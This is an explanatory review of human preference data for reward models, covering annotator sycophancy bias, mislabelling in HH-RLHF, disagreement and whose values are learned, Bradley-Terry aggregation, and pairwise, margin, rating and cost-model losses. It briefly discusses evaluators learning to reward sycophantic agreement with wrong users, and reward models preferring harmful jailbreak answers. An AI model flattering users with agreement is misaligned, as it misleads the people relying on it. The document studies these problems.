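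Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the human labels in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 test items, this grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The team then applied it to 41,783 examples from three datasets and calculated how often annotators preferred the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

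| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, annotators favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is mostly what a developer would want. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, shows the opposite pattern. Its gap of 23.4 points is the clearest sign of sycophancy in the table. Community Alignment, which asked annotators in five countries to choose among four answers, has almost no gap.

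Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the annotators' role explains part of the contrast, since a person voting for a favourite answer may judge differently from one taking part in a study of values. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role. The team adds that even accurate labels can mislead an evaluator. If users in the data are usually right, the evaluator may learn to reward agreement itself and will score sycophantic answers too highly when a user is wrong. A developer can reduce this risk by adding examples in which the user needs correcting.

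### Plain mislabelling

Several teams have searched HH-RLHF for ordinary mistakes, and their results differ widely. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm that compares each label with the labels of similar texts and flags those that don't fit. It flagged 15.1% of the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, compared with 7.0% in BeaverTails and 4.5% in *Safe RLHF*, but people did not check all the flags. Song and colleagues drew 1,490 random pairs from the HH-RLHF training data, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each one beside a similar pair that seemed to contradict it. The model found fault with the random pair's label in 14.9% of cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF at 39%.

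Estimates of annotation error depend on who judges the labels. Song and colleagues also audited HH-RLHF's test data, where Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When they repeated the audit with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Across the whole test set, three other language models disagreed with the human label about 37% of the time, so an error estimate near 39% may include many cases where a model and a person have different preferences.

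Some apparent annotation errors arise because readers misunderstand what the annotators were asked. Zhu and colleagues list one conversation as an error because it is labeled "harmless" even though the model explains how to drug someone at a bar. But HH-RLHF annotators only compared two answers, and the other answer may have been worse.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that this situation is common. They read about 4,200 conversations that annotators had preferred as less harmful. In 11.8%, the reply was acceptable, meaning that the model refused for a good reason or explained the danger. In another 44.5%, the reply was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The labels may be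 accurate as comparisons, but they give an evaluator few examples of good replies and many in which a useless reply was preferred.

HH-RLHF also contains real reversals, including labels that favour harmful instructions over a safe refusal. The task design may have contributed. Annotators had to select the *more* harmful answer, so anyone who forgot this and picked the better one would have reversed the label.

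These reversals seem to do limited damage in training. Song and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the full dataset with Direct Preference Optimization. The trained model agreed with the recorded choice on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of those with a confirmed error. It had mostly learned the general pattern from the rest of the data and applied it to the faulty pairs too. Training can overcome mistakes this way when they contradict the majority of labels, but not when most annotators share the same bias.

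### Training annotators and checking their attention

Developers usually start by training annotators, but the benefit is hard to measure because few projects compare trained and untrained groups. NVIDIA, for instance, did not report how much its entry test for HelpSteer annotators improved the labels. Attention checks catch annotators who are not reading, but do not detect bias in careful readers. In Hosking's experiment, annotators almost always spotted the misplaced answers, but their low opinion of these answers still affected how they judged factual accuracy.

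Written guidelines don't prevent every misunderstanding. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares how experts, students, crowdworkers and language models identify opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. The students and crowdworkers, most of whom had little or no annotation experience, repeatedly misread parts of the guidelines despite efforts to make them clear.

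The training annotators receive can also affect how they record preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, hired annotators through two companies. Those from one company tended to call an answer "better", while those from the other more often said "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the companies trained people differently, although the prompts also differed. An evaluator that learns from the strength of preferences could learn such a habit as if it reflected a real difference between the answers.

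### More labels, and fewer disputed ones

Collecting several labels for each item reduces random error. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. But more labels make the result worse when a persuasive answer misleads most annotators. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

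In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), three or six crowdworkers labelled each of 1,200 items in a German hate-speech task. An expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. Agreement rose to 96.3% on items where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 compared with 0.47), which suggests that much of the crowdworkers' disagreement was random. An expert may be less certain when comparing long answers than when labelling hate speech.

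Each extra label adds to the cost. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, even at 1.5 cents per judgement, collecting ten judgements per comment for each of seven categories of harm would cost roughly $2 million for a collection of about two million comments.

Developers can also discard the items on which annotators disagree. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. As with HelpSteer2, the team kept the three closest judgements and dropped the pair if those were still too far apart. The remaining 40,476 pairs had a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is inflated because the filter removed disagreement. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, roughly 10 points above the previous best. That improvement can't be credited to the filter, because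 the project also used specialist annotators and more varied prompts.

Discarding disputed items wastes labels, and a strict filter also removes real differences of opinion along with the mistakes. HelpSteer2 recognises that people may disagree because their preferences differ, and uses a threshold that leaves some disagreement in the data.

HelpSteer3-Preference added a simpler remedy for the forced choices that Chehbouni's team found. Annotators could say that neither response was valid, and the pair was removed if even one of them did. This loses some data but keeps the less bad of two useless responses from entering the dataset as a good one.

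### Expertise, evidence and help from AI

Annotators who miss factual errors need either more knowledge or a way to look things up. HelpSteer3-Preference required relevant degrees for science and mathematics questions and work experience for programming questions. It encouraged annotators to search the web but banned language-model tools. Experts are scarce, however. In the 2026 sentiment study, they produced the best annotations but had time only for a reduced version of the task.

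*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of relabelling a set of human-verified preferences by how often the new labels agree with the originals. People working without language-model tools agreed with the original labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Labels from a language model under human guidance reached 87% and 77%, and adding retrieved examples raised this to 93% and 84%. The initial gain was probably larger on objective questions because tools can check facts but can't settle matters of taste. However, the original labels came from the team's own annotation process, so the figures partly measure how closely each method imitates that process.

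Sharma and colleagues also recommend assisting annotators. An AI critique that points to a specific false claim would give annotators something to verify, whereas they could simply copy an AI verdict on the whole answer. The Skywork figures don't show the effect of critiques alone, and annotators would need extra time to check each one.

### Repairing labels afterwards

Correcting existing labels is cheaper. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest measured preference improved the reward model. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with a model's judgments, and policies trained on the altered data improved more than those trained on the original.

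Song and colleagues tried a more selective repair. They scored all 160,800 training pairs, which took 9.7 hours on one graphics processor, and then used a language model to check only about 5% of them. Training on the repaired data raised accuracy on the original test set from 68.45% to 68.96%, a small gain, and each version had only one full training run. Deleting every suspicious pair without the language model check worked almost as well, but it discarded 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 that the language model had judged consistent.

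All three repairs let a model override the annotators' labels. This should help with mistakes the model can detect, but if it has the same bias as the annotators towards confident or agreeable answers, it will leave the labels affected by that bias unchanged.

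## Disagreement between annotators and whose values are learned

Correcting a label only makes sense if the label is wrong, and annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One annotator may prefer a 356-word answer full of considerations and another a 53-word answer. The example comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. The paper also examines the individual HelpSteer2 grades, including those that NVIDIA left out of the published data because annotators disagreed too much. It counts a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers, unless every judgement was a tie or only a slight preference. By this measure, annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref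 and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. The table gives the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
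| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Some of these disagreements come from how people read the task. When asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings. Others come from differences in what annotators know. An annotator who has studied physics needs a different explanation of Schrödinger's cat from one who has only heard the name. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6), but errors in the answers explain only a minority of the disagreements.

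### What one score does with a divided group

Suppose annotators judge three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Of these annotators, 60% rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
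| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The Bradley-Terry model must fit these preferences with one score per answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total, so the scores rank the answers by total wins. With C's score set to 0, A scores about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% actually do.

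B may well be the better choice, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But a developer who expected the evaluator to follow the majority would be wrong, and nobody decided that it should score compromises higher instead.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the evaluator's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they had in mind. With hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each place earns points. With two points for first place and one for second, A, B and C would average 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 points per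 voter, the same as their totals above.

The proof assumes that the set of answers is fixed and finite, that the developer samples pairs uniformly and has unlimited data, and that the evaluator can give any answer any score. No real project meets all these assumptions. Even in the small example, the result depends on sampling. If the developer compares A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B tie, and if it compares them more often than that, A comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution that a language model has no fixed list of candidates and keeps changing while developers collect the data. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that training follows some voting rule than for predicting which answer will win.

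The 60% group could also manipulate the result by pretending to prefer C to B. A would then have 1.2 wins, C 1.0 and B 0.8, so the group's favourite, A, would win. Paid annotators seldom have a reason to do this, but an organised group of users voting on a public website might.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. An evaluator trained on the users' choices gives answers about the grants a low score, even though leaving the grants out saves most users only a few seconds and may keep a poorer student from being able to afford college. They prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average benefit of each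 answer. A model fitted to ratings can recover it if one person's 4 means as much as another's. But a small group with extreme views would also count for more, so ratings aren't always an improvement.

When people's differences affect every answer in the same random way, the Bradley-Terry ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit. This fits the earlier finding that random mistakes do little harm to evaluators.

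### Who annotates

The score may depend on who the annotators are. For LaMDA, Google had three people check each reply for harm. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 350 conversations from the same collection and had 123 people in the United States judge all of them. They removed 19 people for careless work, which left 104 judgements per conversation. They also had 173 people in the United States and India judge a second set of 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 judgements per conversation.

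In the smaller set, just over 60% of judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Google's experts disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of the conversations. The expert saw a problem that the majority did not in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in knowledge rather than values, because the experts write Google's guidelines and the questions covered company policy, such as endorsing a brand, as well as harm.

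With so many judgements, a developer can see how much a label based on three people depends on chance. If 40% of the population would call a reply harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will do so about 35% of the time, so the same reply could easily get either label.

The differences between demographic groups are harder to interpret. Latine annotators agreed with one another most by one measure, and white annotators did by two others. Each group had no more than 25 people, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from careless or confused answers.

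For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries on how an assistant should behave, then had them talk to 21 language models and score the answers. The participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were much more divided on whether a model should be aligned with their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26.

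The models' rankings also depended on who gave the feedback. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B seven places lower among those in Asia. These rankings are weak evidence of any culture's taste, because people in different regions talked about different things and developers have since replaced all the models in the study. In a more informative simulation on the American sample, the population was worse off when panels of 100 men chose one model for everybody than when representative panels did. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than the representative panels' choices did, but suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite, out of the four or fewer they saw, only 45% of the time.

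Annotators' choices can reveal differences in their values only if the answers they compare reflect different values. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a religious reply or a secular one, but the data can't show which if both answers are secular. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People in every country differed widely in the values they preferred, while the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular and individualistic values. When the team sampled sets of four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one answer that reflected traditional values.

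Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Policies trained towards a particular set of values barely changed when trained on ordinary samples, but when they were trained on the varied samples, a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original model about 70–90% of the time. The same judge had chosen the training labels, so the experiment tests whether the data can teach a difference in values, not whether real users would like the results.

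The team used this way of sampling to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so a developer can see how their opinions divide. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset of values in several countries, has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has more for both countries, even counting only the prompts that users wrote themselves.

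### Whether harmlessness divides people more than helpfulness

The best comparison comes from projects that asked annotators to judge the same answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on helpfulness more often than on harmlessness, by 2.5 percentage points in *Safe RLHF* and 1.5 points in BeaverTails. These gaps are small, and both projects used prompts that mostly touched on harm.

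Siththaranjan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from HH-RLHF. They trained models to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from hidden context rather than the text. The estimates were 11% for the helpfulness data and 23% for the harmlessness data, or 37% and 47% with a second version of the method. This suggests that harmlessness is more divisive, but Chehbouni's team found that many of the harmlessness comparisons were between two poor replies, which would also make the labels less consistent.

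Which harms the annotators are judging matters more. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the disagreement was about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects academic studies mention most often in cases of self-harm. People agreed more about plainly innocent requests and extreme ones. Because the researchers chose many borderline prompts, the dataset can't show how common disagreement is in ordinary use.

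People can also agree on which harms are worse but disagree on what counts as harmful. The four annotators in *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their median harm ratings for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4. Their agreement on whether models' answers were harmful averaged a kappa of only 0.31. It was lowest for answers that might express pity (0.09) and much higher for physical harm. Each annotator gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability, which may reflect knowledge that the others lacked.

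Overall, annotators seem to disagree slightly more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, but the difference in disagreement between obvious and borderline harms is probably larger than the difference between the two criteria. Annotators also disagree about helpfulness, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One way to respond is to have the evaluator predict a range of scores. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the network gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large if people's opinions of the answer vary. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

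P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the sigmoid does. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance is 76%. If both standard deviations are 3, it falls to 59%. However, a difference of a third of a point with standard deviations of 1 also gives 59%. A single pair therefore can't show whether two answers are controversial or simply close in quality, and the network has to work this out from how similar answers fare in other comparisons. A second version of the method predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

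The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels mixed together, so the hidden context was the criterion behind each label. They then gave each evaluator pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help.

| Evaluator | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
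| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, fixed-score distribution, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, fixed-score distribution, ranked by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted score range, which penalizes divisive answers, roughly halved the jailbreak failures compared with using a single score. The evaluator trained only on harmlessness labels did much better still, and Siththaranjan and colleagues agree that a developer who knows the criterion behind each label could train separate evaluators. Predicting a range is more useful when nobody recorded why annotators disagreed. The jailbreaks date from 2023, and current ones may work differently.

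Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models scored two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. For a model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 grades, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Their own distributional model also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference. It chose the better answer about as accurately as a standard model, but its ability to detect disputed pairs was modest, at 0.62 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting the full range of HelpSteer2 grades raised the HelpSteer2 result to 0.65.

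### Evaluators for groups and individuals

A predicted spread shows that people disagree but not who holds which view. A developer can instead keep track of the annotators and predict each one's judgement. Aroyo and colleagues describe an earlier system that did this for hate speech, using one shared network with a separate prediction for each annotator.

Demographic groups seem a poor basis for separate evaluators. In *PluriHarms*, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, and annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. But annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) also supports this conclusion. Language models' labels showed no consistent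 bias towards any demographic group, and disagreement among people was by far the best predictor of a mismatch between a model and a person.

Individual rating histories are more informative. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict their ratings of 50 others. The average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. GPT-5 did no better. The 5-point improvement is useful, but it requires 100 ratings per person, which few users would provide.

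Personal evaluators suit criteria such as length and format, which affect only the user. They are harder to justify for harm, which can fall on other people. If someone asks for help stalking a former partner and sees nothing wrong with it, an evaluator fitted to that person's views would give a high score to a response that helps, and the former partner would have no say.

### Agreeing on the standard first

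People who disagree about particular answers may still agree on written principles. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write instructions for an ideal assistant, factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness were common themes. Annotators can then judge whether an answer follows an agreed principle, even one they would not have chosen themselves. Sparrow's annotators agreed with each other more when they judged specific rules than when they answered a general question about harm, which is some reason to think this can work.

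People may agree on a principle because it is vague. Nearly everyone wants an assistant to be harmless, and the annotators in *DisaBench* agreed on how to rank the harms, but they still labelled many answers differently. A more detailed principle leaves less to interpretation but is harder to agree on. Someone also has to decide who helps write it, so the question of whose values count comes up before annotation instead of during it.

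### Whether preferences are values at all

All these methods assume that choices between answers, handled properly, show what people value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference is a thin concept because it records only that somebody ranks one option above another, whereas values such as helpfulness and honesty are thick concepts that also describe what is good about an option. An evaluator that learns only the order of two answers has to infer the reason for that order, and may infer it wrongly when scoring a new kind of answer.

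They also object to putting everything on one scale. Someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous one without political freedom may be unable to rank the options, yet not consider them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, adding a small sum of money to one side should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. An annotator who has to pick one answer can't express this. If people in that position choose at random, their choices split 50:50, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers equal scores.

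Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons in a particular context, and may choose differently in another. Moreover, preferring an option does not show that it is acceptable. They conclude that developers should align each system with standards that suit its role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

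There is still a good case for using preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of rational choice behind them has been very successful in economics, and that a score is compact and extends to new choices, unlike a long list of past comparisons. A defender can add that comparisons let ordinary people contradict the experts, since a committee that writes a standard for good medical answers may overlook something that patients notice at once. Negotiating a standard also relies on people's judgements, including about whether particular answers meet it.

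This defence succeeds if developers treat preferences as evidence of values and not as the values themselves. Preferences can then be wrong, and a developer can overrule them for a stated reason. This might be necessary in an example from Kirk and colleagues, where some people want a model that behaves like a human companion despite evidence that this can harm them. The defence is weaker where a developer trains a policy to maximise a score learned from overall choices, because that training makes no allowance for the score being wrong about people's values.

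Evaluators for separate criteria answer part of the objection. An annotator who is asked which answer is more honest has to judge a thick concept, although they still respond by picking one of two answers. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people make decisions by evaluating the options on each value, weighing the values against one another where they can, and then deciding. These steps closely resemble a system with separate evaluators, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues intend them as an account of people, not as a design for AI. They also warn against reducing a value to a simple feature of the text. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for example, an evaluator has to work out what the user is trying to achieve.

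### What separate criteria solve and what they leave

Separate criteria remove one kind of hidden context, because the developer knows which question each annotator was answering. The example of the three answers shows how much this can help. Suppose all the annotators agree on the following grades.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

The 60% group cares mainly about helpfulness and multiplies the harmlessness grade by 0.2 before adding it to the helpfulness grade. Its totals are 4.0 for A, 3.6 for B and 1.6 for C. The 40% group multiplies harmlessness by 2, and its totals are 4, 9 and 7. These totals give the two rankings that the single score could not represent, even though both groups agree on every grade. Two evaluators could therefore learn the grades without any conflict in the data.

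Any weight on harmlessness above one third puts B ahead of A. Collecting more annotations on the two criteria won't show which weight is right, so the developer still has to choose one or ask people about the trade-off directly.

The annotators may instead disagree about the grades themselves. If 40% think A is dangerous and 60% see nothing wrong with it, the harmlessness evaluator learns from the same divided group as before, and its score will again depend on who the annotators are and which pairs they compare. A developer can distinguish these two situations only if the dataset keeps each annotator's label on each criterion, rather than just averages or majority votes.

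## From labels to scores: the training losses

Training adjusts the evaluator's network to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how badly its scores fit the annotators' labels on a criterion. Each form of label requires a different loss, and the loss determines what a score means. A score of 2 might mean that annotators would probably call the answer harmful, that they would usually prefer it to an answer scoring 1, or that they would grade it 2 out of 4.

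### Yes-or-no labels

Labels like "break" and "follow", which Sparrow's developers collected for each rule, suit the log loss. Let t be +1 if the annotator labelled an answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. For an answer with score s,

loss = −log sigmoid(t · s)

where log is the natural logarithm. A score of 2 predicts an 88% chance of the label "harmful". The loss is then 0.13 if the annotator did choose "harmful" and 2.13 if they chose "harmless", so a confident mistake costs much more than a confident success.

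If 30% of annotators would call an answer harmful, the average loss is lowest at a score of −0.85, which the sigmoid turns back into 30%. The score therefore has a natural zero, where both labels are equally likely. However, it measures how likely annotators are to call an answer harmful, not how much harm the answer would do. An insult that everyone notices can score higher than medical advice that only a doctor would recognise as dangerous.

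Rare labels cause a second problem. LaMDA's annotators marked 2.6% of replies as misinformation. An evaluator that scored every reply −3.6 would predict this rate correctly and agree with 97.4% of the labels without distinguishing between replies. Developers can add more breaches to the training data, but the scores will then be too high for ordinary use, where breaches are rarer.

### Comparisons

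For preference pairs, developers apply the same log loss to the difference between two scores:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as the default for preference pairs. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a loss of 0.69, a gap of 1 gives 0.31 and a gap of 3 gives 0.05. If the evaluator scores the rejected answer higher by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training also corrects the evaluator less as the preferred answer's lead grows, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the evaluator ranks wrongly or only just correctly.

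*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising this loss brings the predicted win rates as close as possible to the annotators' actual ones. If annotators choose one answer 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when that answer scores 0.41 higher than the other. If they always choose the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches 0, so the scores can keep moving apart.

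Dai and colleagues limited this drift by adding a small multiple of each squared score to the loss. The penalty also removes some of the freedom to shift all the scores, because large scores now increase the loss. But it doesn't produce a useful threshold. For a pair whose scores differ by 2, the penalty is smallest when the scores are +1 and −1, even if both answers explain how to poison someone.

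### Strength of preference

The basic pairwise loss treats a narrow win like an overwhelming one. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that ignoring the distance between answers can lead an evaluator to overfit, particularly when the labels are noisy. Llama 2's developers had recorded the strength of each preference, and they used it to set a margin m:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

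In the version with larger margins, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". A gap of 3 on a "significantly better" pair then gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, and the gap must reach 6 for the loss to fall back to 0.05.

The benefit was small. Average accuracy on Llama 2's helpfulness test rose from 62.5% to 62.9% with the larger margins and to 63.0% with margins a third of the size. The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it slightly on the closest pairs. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which the team thought could affect reinforcement learning. With margins, the gap between two scores no longer translates directly into a win rate, because a gap of 3 corresponds to even odds for some pairs and a near-certain win for others.

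*HelpSteer2-Preference* puts the strength outside the logarithm:

loss = −m · log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Multiplying each comparison's loss by m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", has the same effect as including a strong preference three times in the data. It sets no minimum gap between scores, but it gives more influence to annotators with strong preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better than B and 40% find B much better. The votes for A have a total weight of 0.6 and those for B 1.2, so the evaluator learns that A wins only a third of the time. This restores some of the information about how much people care that ordinary comparisons lose, provided that annotators mean the same thing by "much better".

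### Ratings

Ratings allow the simplest loss, the squared difference between the score s and the annotator's grade g:

loss = (s − g)²

With squared error, a score that is off by two grades adds four times as much to the loss as a score that is off by one. The score that minimizes the loss for an answer is its average grade, so an answer that half the annotators grade 0 and half grade 4 gets the same score as one that everybody grades 2. Squared error also treats the steps between grades as equal, although the step from useless to slightly useful may matter more than the step from good to excellent.

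In return, the score keeps the meaning of the rating scale. Whatever the prompt, a helpfulness score near 4 means the answer is perfectly helpful, and a score near 0 means it is not helpful. A developer who wants to clean a training set can therefore keep every answer above 3. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so they do not allow such a fixed cutoff. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, the NVIDIA team's best evaluator scored the answers in one test from −33.50 to 2.65.

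Grades miss small differences between answers. The same dataset has both grades and comparisons, and annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades. The squared error would train an evaluator to score both answers in these pairs equally.

### A cost model with a zero point

A developer needs to rank answers by harm and also needs a threshold for which ones count as harmful. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on pairs of answers, using a comparison of the two and a yes-or-no harm label for each. The comparison contributes the usual pairwise loss, −log sigmoid(C(w) − C(l)), where C is the cost, w the more harmful answer and l the less harmful one.

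To include the labels, they imagine an answer y₀ that lies exactly on the border between harmless and harmful, and set its cost to 0. Annotators would find any harmful answer y more harmful than y₀, and under the Bradley-Terry model the chance of that judgement is

sigmoid(C(y) − C(y₀)) = sigmoid(C(y))

If y is harmless, y₀ is the more harmful of the two, and the chance of that judgement is sigmoid(0 − C(y)) = sigmoid(−C(y)). With t equal to +1 for harmful answers and −1 for harmless ones, both cases become sigmoid(t · C(y)). Adding the two imaginary comparisons to the real one gives the full loss:

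loss = −log sigmoid(C(w) − C(l)) − log sigmoid(t(w) · C(w)) − log sigmoid(t(l) · C(l))

The last two terms are the log loss for yes-or-no labels. A harm label therefore works as a comparison with the border answer. Nobody has to write that answer, because the formula uses only its cost.

If a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1, the comparison between them, with a gap of 3, adds 0.05 to the loss. The harmful label adds 0.13 and the harmless label 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs makes them 5 and 2. The comparison still adds 0.05, and the term for the harmful answer falls to 0.01. But the harmless answer now has a positive cost, so its term rises to 2.13 and the total to about 2.18. Training only on comparisons would not favor either pair of costs. Since the border answer has a cost of 0 for every prompt, the labels also make costs comparable between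 prompts.

The same cost now has to fit both the harm labels and the comparisons, which can conflict. If 90% of annotators would label each of two answers harmful, a cost of about 2.2 for each answer fits the labels best. If 90% also think the first is worse than the second, a gap of about 2.2 between their costs fits the comparison best. Training can only compromise between the two, so a developer can't read the cost as an exact probability of harm.

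### How accurate the cost model was

Dai and colleagues repeated data collection, evaluator training and policy training three times. The table shows how often each round's evaluators ranked test pairs correctly, and how often the sign of the cost matched the harm label.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking by helpfulness | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model, ranking by harmlessness | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
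| Cost model, harmful or harmless | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

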